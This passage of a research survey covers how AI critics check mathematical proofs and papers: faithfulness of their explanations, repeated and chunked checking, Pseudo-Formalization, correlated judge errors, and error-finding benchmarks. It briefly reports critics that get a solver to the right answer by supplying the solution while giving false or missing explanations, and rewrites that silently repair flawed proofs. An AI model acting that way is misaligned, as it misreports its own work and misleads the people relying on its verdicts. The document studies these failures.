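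Polezhaev and colleagues give no figures for how often this happened, and their main experiments concern other tasks. In one, the agent must search a set of passages for evidence, so the critic can't supply a full solution from what it has seen. There, a 4-billion-parameter critic raised the success rate of a solver of the same size from 21.6% to 46.9%, and that of Kimi K3, a much stronger model, from 38.6% to 51.0%. Training a critic on outcomes can therefore produce useful advice, but on a self-contained mathematics problem it is easier for the critic to supply the full solution instead.

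Repair is a poor test of the critic's explanation because a critic can get the solver to the right answer by handing over a solution. The critic could describe the error falsely, or not at all, and the repair would still succeed. The accuracy figures for Critique-RL don't rule this out. Its verdict reward wouldn't prevent it either, since a critic that solves the problem can also tell whether the first answer is right. Copying is less likely to account for a successful repair when the solver is much stronger than the critic, as when DeepCritic's 7-billion-parameter critic helped a model ten times its size.

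### Whether the explanation reflects the verdict

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led to the verdict. A critic might solve the cosine problem, get 152, find that the solution's answer is 28, and only then look for a faulty step. Its objection to step 3 would be true, but the mismatch between the answers would have decided the verdict. The distinction matters when a flawed solution reaches the right final answer, because a critic that relies on comparing answers then has no mismatch to prompt a search for the error. This would fit Sun and colleagues' finding that models miss flaws far more often when the final answer is right.

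One way to study faithfulness is to look inside the model. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small language models to write an explanation followed by a claim that a program could check. They also trained a simple classifier to predict the program's result from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing the explanation. The training objective was

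L = L_LM + λ_claim · L_claim + λ_cons · L_cons.

The first term trains the model to predict the text, the second to make the right claim, and the third to produce hidden states for the explanation from which a classifier can decode the program's result. Ananthula and Kumarappan asked whether this decodability also makes explanations faithful.

In an artificial task, models trained without the third term made the right claim every time. But in the harder version, the classifier could recover the result from the explanation's hidden states in only 4.7% of cases, so the explanations played little part in the claims. The best versions trained with the third term reached 100% on both measures.

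Ananthula and Kumarappan then replaced the hidden states of one explanation with those of another. In the first layer, this changed the claim to match the new states in 73–89% of cases, compared with 31% for models trained without the third term. So the training gave the explanation's hidden states a real influence on the claim. This is stronger evidence than decodability alone, because information can be present in a model without affecting its output.

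The written explanations could still be wrong. In a task about computer code, the classifier recovered the correct result from the hidden states in 98.6% of cases, and the model made correct claims, but its fluent explanations described unrelated algorithms. GPT-2 failed the same way, although it had already learned to write ordinary English, so a lack of basic writing ability doesn't explain the failure.

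The result shows that finding the right information inside a model isn't enough to establish that its explanation is faithful, because the words may not express that information. It doesn't show how often a modern critic's explanations are unfaithful, since the models studied are tiny by current standards and none of them is a step-level critic.

#### Tests that use only the text

A simpler check is whether the verdict follows from the explanation. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes an audit of 7,566 lines written by a model trained to search for solutions by elimination. In the most common type of elimination line, the model lists numbers, states that none of them match and drops the candidate. The arithmetic was correct in all 390 of these lines, but the conclusion followed from it in only 34.9% of them. In the rest, the model dropped candidates that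 matched according to its own numbers. A critic could also do a correct calculation and then give a verdict that contradicts it.

A critic's reasons can be consistent with its verdict without having influenced it. To test whether they did, researchers can remove a step of the reasoning and ask the model again. *ICE* (2026) reports that two commercial models had similar accuracy on grade-school problems (93% and 95%) but scored 0.86 and 0.01 on how much their answers depended on the written steps, which suggests that the second model didn't need those steps.

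The result also depends on what the researchers remove. DeepSeek-R1-7B's reasoning scored 0.13 for necessity when they removed individual tokens but 0.80 when they removed whole steps. The comparison used only 50 problems, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any single faithfulness score.

A third method adds a hint to the question and checks whether the model follows it without saying so. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that this test labels at least 80% of explanations unfaithful for every model, dataset and type of hint tried, but argues that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint "a teacher marked step 3 wrong" might lead a critic to examine step 3 and find that the identity fails at 30°. The critique would omit the hint but still give a reason that affected the verdict.

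### What each test can establish

The table applies the first two tests to five possible critiques of the cosine solution. The second judge follows the rules of DeepSeekMath-V2. The last column gives the likely result of a repair attempt.

| Critique | Right step? | Second judge | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 3 is wrong. The identity fails at θ = 30°. | Yes | Accepts | Likely to succeed |
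| Step 3 is wrong, because 180 − 208 is 28 and not −28. | Yes | Rejects | Gives 28 again |
| Step 2 is wrong, because n may not exceed 180. | No | Rejects | May succeed if the solver starts again |
| There is no error. | No | Accepts | Leaves 28 unchanged |
| Step 3 is wrong. Write cos 208° = cos 152°, so n = 152. | Yes | Accepts | Succeeds by copying |

Both tests catch the false reason in the second critique. A second judge can check whether reported faults are real, including in proofs, but the result is only as reliable as the judge. The fourth critique passes because the judge doesn't look for faults the critique missed. Repair can show that a critique and a solver together reach the right answer, but not that the explanation was responsible. It also requires a known answer or, for proofs, another verifier to judge the repaired version.

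Neither test can show whether the first critique describes how the critic found the error. To check this, a researcher could change the solution's last line to n = 152, leave step 3 as it is, and see whether the critic still rejects step 3. If it doesn't, the final answer probably determined its original verdict. But even a critic that passes this test may be wrong about the mathematics. DeepCritic's explanation for rejecting the step about y − 2 and y + 2 was false, though it may have faithfully described why DeepCritic rejected the step.

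## Splitting a proof into parts and checking it repeatedly

A critic's accuracy also depends on how people use it. Without training it further, they can run it several times on the same proof and combine the verdicts, or split the proof into parts and have it check each part separately.

### Rejecting a proof after one objection

Pessimistic aggregation means checking a proof several times and rejecting it if any check reports an error. Suppose a single check misses an error with probability m and raises a false alarm on a sound proof with probability f. If k checks are independent, they all miss the error with probability mᵏ, and at least one raises a false alarm on a sound proof with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. The table shows the results for m = 40% and f = 5%.

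| Checks | Errors missed | Sound proofs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 16% | 10% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 19% |
| 8 | 0.07% | 34% |

Rejecting a third of the sound proofs can be worthwhile when most proofs are wrong. If only 10 proofs in 100 are sound, a single check accepts on average 9.5 sound proofs and 36 flawed ones, so just 21% of the accepted proofs are sound. With eight checks, that share rises to 99%.

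Majority voting reduces missed errors much less. With the same miss rate, a majority of nine checks would still miss the error 27% of the time. If a single check finds an error only 40% of the time, a majority of nine does worse than one check, missing the error 73% of the time. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared the two rules on 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. As they added checks, the score hardly changed with majority voting but improved steadily with pessimistic aggregation.

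### Why real checks gain less

The table assumes that the checks are independent. Suppose instead that the critic always misses 30% of errors and misses each of the others one time in seven. A single check still misses 40% of errors on average, but eight checks together miss 30%, and further checks don't help. Among the 100 proofs above, eight checks would accept 27 flawed ones and about 7 sound ones. Only 20% of the accepted proofs would be sound, slightly less than after a single check.

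Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two responses is better. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For a panel of ten, made up of five small open models with two prompts each, ρ was 0.21, which gives 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. If two checks of a proof had that correlation and each missed 40% of errors, both would miss 29% of them instead of 16%.

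Choosing models from different companies may not help much. In the same study, the errors of leading models from different companies correlated about as strongly (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more overlap between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models in general. Leading models and small open ones shared few errors (0.07). Yet majority voting was slightly less accurate with a mixed panel of eleven models (91.5%) than with the three strong models alone (93.3%). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which redundant votes from weaker models dilute the best model's judgement. These figures come from comparing responses, not from checking proofs. Repeated runs of a single model probably share even more mistakes.

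False alarms also recur on the same proofs, so pessimistic aggregation rejects fewer correct proofs than the table suggests. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, one check by GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of the correct proofs. If its false alarms were independent, only 38% would pass all 12 checks, and balanced F1 could not exceed 55%. The actual score was 87%, which is possible only if at least 77% of the correct proofs passed all 12 checks.

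### Unanimous and majority votes

The same rule works with several models, each checking once. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive open models grade the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench using reference solutions. A proof passed if it earned at least 6 of the 7 points, and human graders had passed 341 by that standard.

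| Rule | Proofs accepted | Accepted against the human grade | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least two of three models pass the proof | 418 | 107 | 0.744 | 0.912 |
| All three pass it | 310 | 45 | 0.855 | 0.777 |

Precision here is the share of accepted proofs that the human graders also passed, and recall is the share of proofs passed by the graders that the models also accepted. Requiring unanimity removed 62 bad proofs but also 46 good ones.

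Agreement with the human graders was nearly the same under both rules, at 86.3% for majority voting and 87.9% for unanimity. Grayzel predicted that unanimity would agree with the graders more often than majority voting on 600 proofs that he had not used to choose the models or rules. The two tied at 87.3%, but unanimity was again more precise (0.861 against 0.776). On ProofBench, a separate set of 435 proofs, unanimity raised precision from 0.786 to 0.887 but lowered recall from 0.819 to 0.585. Which rule is better depends on whether accepting a bad proof is worse than rejecting a good one.

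Gemma-4-31B, the third model, contributed almost nothing to the unanimous vote because it passed nearly every proof that the other two passed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B alone gave the same verdict as all three models on all but one proof. Using different models may not be necessary. On about 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human graders 85.1% of the time in single runs and 88.8% when a proof had to pass three runs. The three-model version averaged 90.2%.

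All these judges had a reference solution, so the results may not carry over to proofs without one. With a reference solution, GPT-OSS-120B judged 200 proofs about as well as Claude Opus 4.7, at roughly a hundredth of the cost.

### Testing each possible grade

MABGrader, which Ospanov and colleagues tried on Trojan-Bench, has a model rate its own written defences of the eight possible grades. After one rating for each grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, a program decides which defence the model should rate next. It chooses the grade g with the highest value of

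μ_g + c√(2 ln t / N_g),

where μ_g is the grade's average rating so far, N_g is how many ratings it has received, t is the number of the round, and c is 0.25. The second term favours grades with few ratings. Suppose that in round 13 grade 3 has an average of 0.75 from four ratings, while grade 6 has 0.5 from one. Their values are about 1.03 and 1.07, so grade 6 gets another rating even though its average is lower.

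The main results come from 16 rounds, half of which are used to rate each grade for the first time. The table compares the method's agreement with the experts, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, with that of majority voting over 16 attempts. The voting uses the best of the prompts that Ospanov and colleagues borrowed from ProofGrader.

| Model | Majority of 16 | MABGrader |
| --- | --- | --- |
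| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The advertised improvement of 26.4% is the average of the relative gains for these four models, including a gain of zero for the strongest grader. Qwen3.5-27B's majority vote scored only 0.30 with another prompt, so changing the prompt accounts for about 40% of the gain from 0.30 to 0.57. MABGrader needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't be used on new theorems.

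### Checking a proof in chunks

A critic can check a proof a few lines at a time. In the simplest version that Huang and colleagues tested, a program splits the proof into chunks, each with at most a fixed number of lines. Each call shows the model the entire proof but tells it to check only one chunk.

Checking small chunks wastes effort on proofs with obvious errors, so the progressive version starts with one check of the whole proof. If that check finds no error, the model checks each half, then each quarter, stopping after any round that finds an error. Three rounds require at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. The table gives results for the 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench.

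| Model | Method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof | Cost per proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | One reading | 78% | 2,976 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12 readings | 87% | 35,676 | $0.071 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, three rounds | 85% | 7,147 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One reading | 52% | 3,089 | $0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 readings | 77% | 40,667 | $0.018 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Progressive, three rounds | 79% | 11,680 | $0.005 |

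Across all 1,000 proofs, the progressive method raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%.

Part of the saving in tokens comes from stopping early rather than from using chunks. For GPT-5-mini, 12 readings used 12 times as many tokens as one, so Huang and colleagues evidently ran all 12 even when the first had already rejected the proof. Simple repetition could stop early too, and a comparison with that version would show how much the chunks contribute. There is some reason to doubt that they help, since Barkallah and colleagues found that asking about one step at a time, with the whole solution in view, did worse than ordinary reading. But a chunk of several lines may be easier to judge than a single step, and the progressive method also includes a reading of the whole proof.

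The progressive method also helped Gemini 3 Pro Preview write proofs for the six problems of the 2025 IMO. The model scored 13 out of 42 on its own, 17 when it revised its work after up to 12 whole-proof checks, and 22 with progressive checks, which used a quarter fewer tokens than whole-proof checks. Four of the five points separating the two methods came from one problem, so their ranking is uncertain.

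#### Disputed false alarms

Some of the proofs that the progressive method rejected may be wrong even though the benchmark counts them as correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 70 cases in which a model rejected a proof that the benchmark's graders had given full marks. They judged that 9 of GPT-5's 20 objections identified critical errors the graders had missed, 9 identified minor faults and 2 were nonsense. They judged 18 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 20 objections to be nonsense. They conclude that the benchmark underestimates strong critics.

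This review could only improve the critics' scores, because it left out flawed proofs that the critics had accepted. It was also not blind, since the reviewers saw the objections. In a blind test, Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 15 proofs that humans had passed but the unanimous vote had rejected, and it rejected 8 of them. Its verdicts often depended on a convention, such as whether a solver may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

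#### Dividing a proof by what it must establish

Splitting a proof by line count can put a break in the middle of an argument. *Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage* proposes listing what the proof has to establish, such as the conditions of each theorem it uses and every case it must cover, and then checking each item. On the first 50 proofs of a 300-proof test, this raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, a difference of four proofs. On the full test, progressive checking remained the best method, at 90.0%.

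### Pseudo-Formalization

Unlike the methods described so far, Pseudo-Formalization rewrites the proof. It keeps the proof in ordinary mathematical English but gives it the structure of a formal proof. Barkallah and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026, and it exposed the strengthened lemma in the IMO 2024 problem.

The first stage divides the proof into modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof. The flawed cosine solution, which claims that n = 28, might become:

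| Module | Premises | Conclusion | Modules used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lemma 1.1 | θ is any angle | cos θ = cos(θ − 360°) | None |
| Lemma 1.2 | θ is any angle | cos θ = cos(180° − θ) | None |
| Proposition 1 | None | cos 568° = cos 28° | Lemmas 1.1 and 1.2 |
| Theorem | n is between 0 and 180, and cos n° = cos 568° | n = 28 | Proposition 1 |

The last column defines a dependency graph, with an arrow from each module to the modules it uses. The graph may not contain a loop, because that would make the argument circular. A second structure records which modules inherit premises from a larger module, so that an assumption such as "n is odd" does not have to be restated in every lemma.

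In the second stage, the model checks each module in a separate call. It receives the module's premises, conclusion and proof, along with the statements of the other modules that the module uses. The model must assume those statements are true, and must also check that the proof meets the conditions of each result it cites. Here, Proposition 1 passes because it follows from the two lemmas, but Lemma 1.2 fails because θ = 30° is a counterexample.

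Checking many modules many times makes a false alarm more likely. The rewritten solutions in Hard2Verify have about ten modules each, so eight runs involve about 80 checks. If each check had an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, 55% of sound proofs would receive at least one. In a third stage, calibration, the model therefore checks the objections against the original solution and assigns the ones it keeps to the original steps.

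The final stage repeats the whole process, starting from a fresh rewrite each time. A step counts as wrong if any run marks it wrong.

#### What the theorem assumes

Barkallah and colleagues prove that the amount of text needed for each check is bounded, however long the proof, if the modules are short and not deeply nested. Their theorem also assumes that checking time is proportional to a module's length, although a two-line claim can take hours to verify. The theorem takes the rewritten proof as given, so it doesn't guarantee that the rewrite is faithful to the original or that the model's verdicts are right.

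#### Results on Hard2Verify

Barkallah and colleagues compared their method, Pseudo-Formalization, with ordinary reading on the 200 solutions marked by Pandit and colleagues, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. After eight runs, both found roughly 90% of the wrong steps, but Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per solution. Its advantage was less consistent in judging whole solutions, where it found more of the flawed ones but was not always more precise.

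Eight runs of Pseudo-Formalization take far more model calls than eight ordinary readings. A single run needs one call to rewrite the solution, about ten to compare the modules with the original, another ten to check them, and one to calibrate. More ordinary readings would not close the gap in false flags, since under pessimistic aggregation they can only add flags. But without calibration, Pseudo-Formalization did worse than ordinary reading, so calibration may account for much of the improvement. The experiments did not test an important alternative use of the extra calls, which is to calibrate the objections from ordinary readings. That would show how much of the benefit requires rewriting. Some of it probably does, since rewriting helped even when the model judged the whole solution in one call.

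### When rewriting changes the proof

A model that rewrites a flawed proof may fix it. In the cosine example, it might correct the false identity by writing Lemma 1.2 as cos θ = −cos(180° − θ), then adjust the later lines to reach n = 152. Every module would pass, although the original solution was wrong. The model might also introduce an error into a sound step. The solver correctly states that adding or subtracting 360° leaves the cosine unchanged. If the model rewrites this as a claim that two angles have the same cosine only when they differ by a multiple of 360°, the check will find an error that the solver never made.

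To keep the rewrite faithful to the original proof, Barkallah and colleagues instruct the model not to repair, strengthen or silently correct the argument. Separate calls then compare each module with the original and return any discrepancies for another attempt. After three attempts, the process continues even if discrepancies remain. In the calibration prompt, they also tell the model not to excuse a real gap just because the rewrite filled it. Removing the comparison with the original lowered performance only slightly and saved about a quarter of the cost. The rewrites may have been mostly faithful already, or the comparison may miss many of the changes.

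Repeated runs offer some protection against repairs, because the module checks have a chance of finding an error if it survives in just one of the eight rewrites. But a model may make an obvious correction every time. When Barkallah and colleagues moved to research-level proofs, they saved money by reusing one rewrite for all runs, so a repair in that rewrite would hide the error from every module check. Repeated rewriting can make things worse when unfaithful changes create errors, since each new rewrite can introduce another false objection for the calibration stage to remove.

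The Hard2Verify results reflect both kinds of change but don't show how often either occurs. Researchers could measure repairs directly by planting known errors in sound proofs and counting how many remain after the rewriting. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write their proofs in modules from the start. New AI-written proofs would then need no translation, though existing proofs still would.

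## Finding errors in research papers

Research papers are longer than competition solutions, and nobody has marked every step in them. Researchers therefore mostly test critics on errors that someone has already found, such as those that authors announced in corrections or referees listed in reviews.

A list of known errors in a paper is rarely complete, which can distort a critic's measured precision and recall. Suppose a paper contains five errors, but its authors have announced only one. A critic flags four passages, and three of these flags are real errors, including the announced one. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%, but measured against the list of known errors, they are 25% and 100%.

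Real errors that aren't on the list count as false alarms, so the measured precision is normally a lower bound. Measured recall can be too low or too high. If the critic had found the other four errors and missed the announced one, its measured recall would have been 0%, although it had found 80% of the errors. The list also contains only errors that somebody noticed, so recall on it may overstate how well a critic finds errors that nobody has noticed yet.

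### Errors that authors later corrected

To build ArxivMathGradingBench, Barkallah and colleagues searched mathematics papers posted to the preprint site arXiv between 2023 and 2025. They looked for revised versions with author comments that mention fixing a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition, then checked the candidates by hand until they had 100 papers with 109 known errors. A critic reads the PDF of the flawed version and lists where it finds errors, and a language model decides which of these match the known ones.

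The errors vary widely in importance, but a critic gets the same credit for finding any of them. In one paper, the proof of Lemma 5 fails, and the authors say in the revision comment that the main result may not be true. In another, the authors corrected a calculation in Lemma 4.1 and their main results did not change. In a third, the authors reported only "minor corrections" to a theorem and a lemma.

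The labels show where an error is but not why it is an error. A critic that rejects Lemma 5 for a false reason still scores a hit, which can make its measured precision too high. It is therefore a lower bound only if such hits are rarer than real errors missing from the list.

Barkallah and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini both by having it read the whole paper and by using Pseudo-Formalization, which rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks each one. After eight runs, both methods still missed about 40% of the known errors and raised several flags per paper that matched no known error. Pseudo-Formalization found more known errors and raised fewer unmatched flags, whatever the number of runs. On a subset of 35 papers, it also did better with the smaller GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4.

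On the competition solutions in Hard2Verify, the same model missed only about 10% of the wrong steps after an equal number of runs. Papers are much longer, which probably explains part of the difference, but their mathematics is also more advanced, and the model has to read formulas from a PDF instead of plain text. The comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

#### MathErrataBench

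MathErrataBench, a larger test of the same kind, includes newer and stronger models. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes it in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team's report on a family of open models. The test has 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues, most of which come from corrections in later versions. Critics receive the LaTeX source, the text file from which authors produce the PDF, so they don't have to recognize formulas on a page.

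An issue can be any claim, definition, algorithm or proof step that is false, incomplete or unsupported. For example, one theorem claims that the error of a numerical method shrinks in proportion to h⁴, where h is the step size, but the formula gives only h³. Halving the step size would therefore reduce the error by a factor of 8 rather than 16. In another paper, an algorithm simulates quantities that must never be negative, but it uses a random process that is negative half the time when started from zero.

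The K2 Team rates each issue by the repair it needs. A minor issue needs only a short local fix, a moderate one needs a new argument or a somewhat weaker claim, and a serious one needs an essentially new proof or means losing a major result. The table gives scores for 7 of the 11 models the team tested.

| Model | Issues found | Serious issues found | Issues found and described exactly | Papers with every issue found |
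| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 95.7% | 42.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 83.0% | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 80.9% | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9% | 78.7% | 26.4% | 16.5% |
| GLM-5.3 (open model) | 51.5% | 89.4% | 25.2% | 17.0% |
| K2-Horizon-375B-A23B (open model) | 35.7% | 55.3% | 15.5% | 12.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 21.6% | 53.2% | 9.6% | 6.0% |

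An exact description requires the right severity and type of issue and, for a formal result, the right label, such as "Lemma 5".

Every model found a larger share of the serious issues than of all issues, and GPT-6 Astra missed 2 of the 47 serious ones. This is encouraging for readers who mainly want to know whether a paper's results hold. With only 47 serious issues, though, the sampling error on most of these scores is about five points or more. Finding every issue is much harder. The 11 models together found 645 of the 717 issues, and in 85 of the 200 papers no single model found every issue.

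These scores measure only recall, because the test doesn't penalize extra reports. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, while the other models reported between 2 and 7, so part of its lead may come from reporting more. It found 555 known issues in 200 papers, or fewer than three per paper, so roughly 12 of its 15 reports per paper probably matched nothing on the list. Some of these may be real errors that the authors never corrected, but nobody has checked how many. The models also ran at different levels of reasoning effort, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini-3.8-Flash at medium and the others at their maximum.

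The models did poorly on overclaims, where authors claim more in the text than their mathematics supports. Competition tests hardly cover this kind of error. In one paper, the authors claim faster convergence than their analysis proves. On average, the models found 35% of overclaims, compared with 53% of broken proof steps. Every proof step can be correct in a paper that overclaims, so a critic has to compare the authors' description of a theorem with the theorem itself.

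### Research proofs with referee reports

Referees can explain in their reports why a step fails as well as where. The First Proof project has produced such reports by testing AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten problems to four systems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and academic teams built the other three on public models. One system failed to answer one problem, which left 39 solutions.

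Thirty experts refereed the solutions in June 2026, as they would for a mathematics journal. Each solution had two or three referees in its field. The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names, so the referees didn't know which system had written a solution. The referees gave the most weight to correctness, but also commented on novelty, exposition and citations. Each solution received one of four grades:

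- essentially flawless
- requires minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct
- requires major revisions, for a flaw that takes significant work to repair
- rejected, for a strategy that can't clearly be saved.

For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution received one of the top two grades.

The referees often found that the AI-written proofs treated routine parts in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest steps. Some proofs stated that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that don't contain the claimed result. Such proofs are difficult for a critic because most of their steps are sound and the doubtful one may be a single confident sentence. An article by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences quotes Abouzaid as saying that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

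The organizers accounted for this burden in the scoring of the third batch, in October 2026. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, an incorrect solution could receive a negative score, while a blank answer or an acknowledged partial result received zero for correctness. A system with a reliable critic should do better under this rule because it can withhold proofs the critic rejects.

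#### From referee reports to a test for critics

Barkallah and colleagues turned the second-batch reports into FirstProofGradingBench. They left out one system whose proofs each had many errors, then kept only the solutions that the referees unanimously rated either essentially flawless or in need of major revisions. This left 3 correct proofs and 13 flawed ones. GPT-5.5 merged the referees' objections into 24 distinct errors, each with the faulty passage and a description of the problem. A critic gets credit only if it correctly explains the error, so a false objection to a flawed lemma doesn't count.

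Some of these errors are in definitions. One proof about von Neumann algebras takes the term "boundary piece" from an existing theory but defines it wrongly. Competition problems rarely cause this difficulty because they use standard terms or define their own. In a research proof, a critic may have to look up a definition before it can judge the steps that depend on it.

Barkallah and colleagues therefore let the critic, GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, search the web. They told it to check that every object was well defined and that the proof used each cited result correctly and addressed the assigned problem. They blocked the First Proof website and GitHub, where the model might have found the referee reports, and reviewed the list of sites it visited.

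| Method, one run | Errors found | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the whole proof | 54% | 76% |
| Pseudo-Formalization | 66% | 77% |

There were 24 errors to find, so the difference in recall is only about three errors. More runs raised Pseudo-Formalization's recall to 71%, which means it found about one more error, but hardly helped ordinary reading. GPT-5.5 evidently missed mostly the same errors each time it read a proof. Because both methods could search the web, the comparison doesn't show how much searching contributed.

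Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' list as complete, which would make this precision an exact measurement instead of a lower bound. The list is probably incomplete, because the referees had to grade each proof, and someone who has found a flaw that requires major revisions has little reason to list every other one. But it seems much more complete than the authors' corrections. The precision figures imply only four or five unmatched flags across all 16 proofs, compared with several per paper on ArxivMathGradingBench, although the critic was also a stronger model.

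The test excludes proofs on which the referees disagreed, which makes it easier because those proofs are probably the hardest to judge. It also includes only three correct proofs, too few to show how often a critic would reject sound research.

### Scans of the literature

Researchers have also run critics on thousands of papers that have no list of known errors. The number of flags means little until people check a sample of them.

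*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports a scan of mathematics papers on arXiv. For each theorem, a language model wrote its own proof and compared it with the one in the paper, giving verdicts such as "paper wrong, model correct" or "both wrong". The scan reported errors in 11.4% of 20,666 papers on dynamical systems, 9.6% of 23,761 papers on numerical analysis and 6.1% of 3,720 papers on category theory.

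These are rates of flagged papers, and Rivin reports no systematic human check of the flags, so the true error rates could be quite different. Suppose the critic catches 80% of flawed papers. If it never flags a sound paper, the 9.6% flag rate for numerical analysis means that 12% of the papers are flawed. If it flags 6% of sound papers, only about 5% are flawed, and most of the flags are false.

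The scan also reported errors in seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. In four of the seven, its verdicts also marked the model's own proof as wrong. In one of these, Euler considers when a sum of powers of x has a finite expression. The model's counterexample uses the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, which give the sum (1 + x)/(1 − x³). This formula is correct, but the gaps between exponents, described as unbounded in the model's output, are only 1 and 2. A reader can't rely on this objection without working out what Euler claimed and whether the example still contradicts it.

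The report's figures are also inconsistent. It puts the scan at over 37,000 papers in the abstract and over 65,000 in the conclusion, while the papers in its table of error rates add up to 48,996. It gives the error rate for category theory as 0% in some places and 6.1% in others. The scan shows that a model can produce many objections to mathematics papers, but it is weak evidence about how many of those papers are wrong.

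In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) checked their flags more carefully. Their AI Checker uses GPT-5 first to look for objective mistakes in a paper and then to remove false alarms. They ran it on 2,500 papers from two major machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. These numbers are far higher than Rivin's, partly because the checker counts wrong cross-references, mismatched tables and errors in formulas that don't affect the results.

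The team then reviewed all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%, which suggests that many unmatched flags in other tests could also be real errors. But the reviewers were the study's authors, and they saw the checker's reasoning before judging, which may have made them more willing to agree. The 60 papers were also not typical, because the team chose them at random from those in which the checker had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake.

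Many false alarms came from misreading the document. One paper correctly stated a convergence rate of 1/√n, but the PDF-to-text software dropped the square root, so the checker flagged a rate of 1/n. Another paper used Z for a vector of probabilities and defined it clearly, but the checker still flagged it, perhaps because Z usually has a different meaning in that field. A test that gives critics clean text in standard notation would miss both problems.

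### Flags that are true but trivial

The AI Checker's precision was 83% if minor mistakes count as errors and 27% if they don't. Of its 316 flags, 53 were false, 177 identified real but minor mistakes, and 86 identified mistakes that could affect a paper's results or mislead a reader. An author preparing a final version may want all the correct flags, but a referee deciding whether a theorem holds has to read about four flags for each one that matters.

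In ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, a step is either wrong or not, so a critic's score doesn't measure how much of its output is worth reading. A critic of research papers also has to rank its objections by importance. The AI Checker did this moderately well. It classified 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the reviewers agreed on 62 of them. By reading only those 76, the reviewers would have seen 72% of the mistakes they considered substantive.

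People also disagree about which mistakes are substantive. One paper claimed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite. (A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if xᵀMx is never negative.) This is false in general. The checker called the mistake minor, but the human reviewer called it substantive. Bianchi and colleagues found similar disagreements among the human reviewers, and advise caution about the exact number of substantive mistakes. On MathErrataBench, only 41% to 56% of the issues a model found also had the correct severity, type and label, though some of the mismatches could be in the label rather than the severity.

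### Planting errors in papers instead

Researchers can avoid some of these uncertainties by planting errors they know to be serious. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) started from 623 papers accepted at a major machine learning conference in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 listed the main claims of each paper, then rewrote one or more passages so that a claim no longer held. The same model then tried to find each error in the altered paper, and the team discarded the errors it found. After this and other filters, the test had 713 altered papers, 448 with an error by Gemini and 265 with one by GPT-5. People examined 118 of the planted errors and judged 110 valid.

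Critics may list up to ten suspicious passages per paper, starting with the most important. GPT-5 did best among five models from 2025. Its first passage contained the planted error in 9.0% of papers, and its full list did in 39.1%.

These scores are low partly because the filter removes errors that a strong model can find. Bianchi and colleagues used no such filter when they inserted 90 errors into five of their own papers. The errors ranged from simple miscalculations to mistakes that require specialist knowledge. The team's GPT-5 checker found 60.0% of them. The checker was built for this task and the scoring rules differ, but the choice of errors probably explains much of the gap.

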